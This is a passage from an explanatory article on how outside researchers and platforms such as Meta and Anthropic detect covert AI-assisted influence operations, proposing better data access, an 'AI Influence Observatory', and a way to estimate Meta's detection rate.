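Outside investigators have already found operations that companies later acted on. A tip from a group that tracks Wagner, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic. GLOBSEC, a think tank based in Slovakia, first drew attention to a fake research institute that belonged to a Russian network Meta later described. It is unclear from these cases how much more researchers would find with better access to platform data.

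Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to give independent researchers access that protects users' privacy. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil society groups and international institutions that would publish verified reports of incidents.

Better access would also let outsiders test Meta's claim that its detection works. If researchers used their own methods to find 20 covert networks, and Meta had already caught 12 of them, that would suggest Meta catches about 60% of such networks. The true figure would be lower if the best-hidden networks escaped both groups, as they probably would.

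Meta publishes technical details of networks it has removed, but researchers would also need data on active accounts for this test. Even then, they could learn little about what an agent writes in encrypted conversations unless the recipients chose to share the messages.
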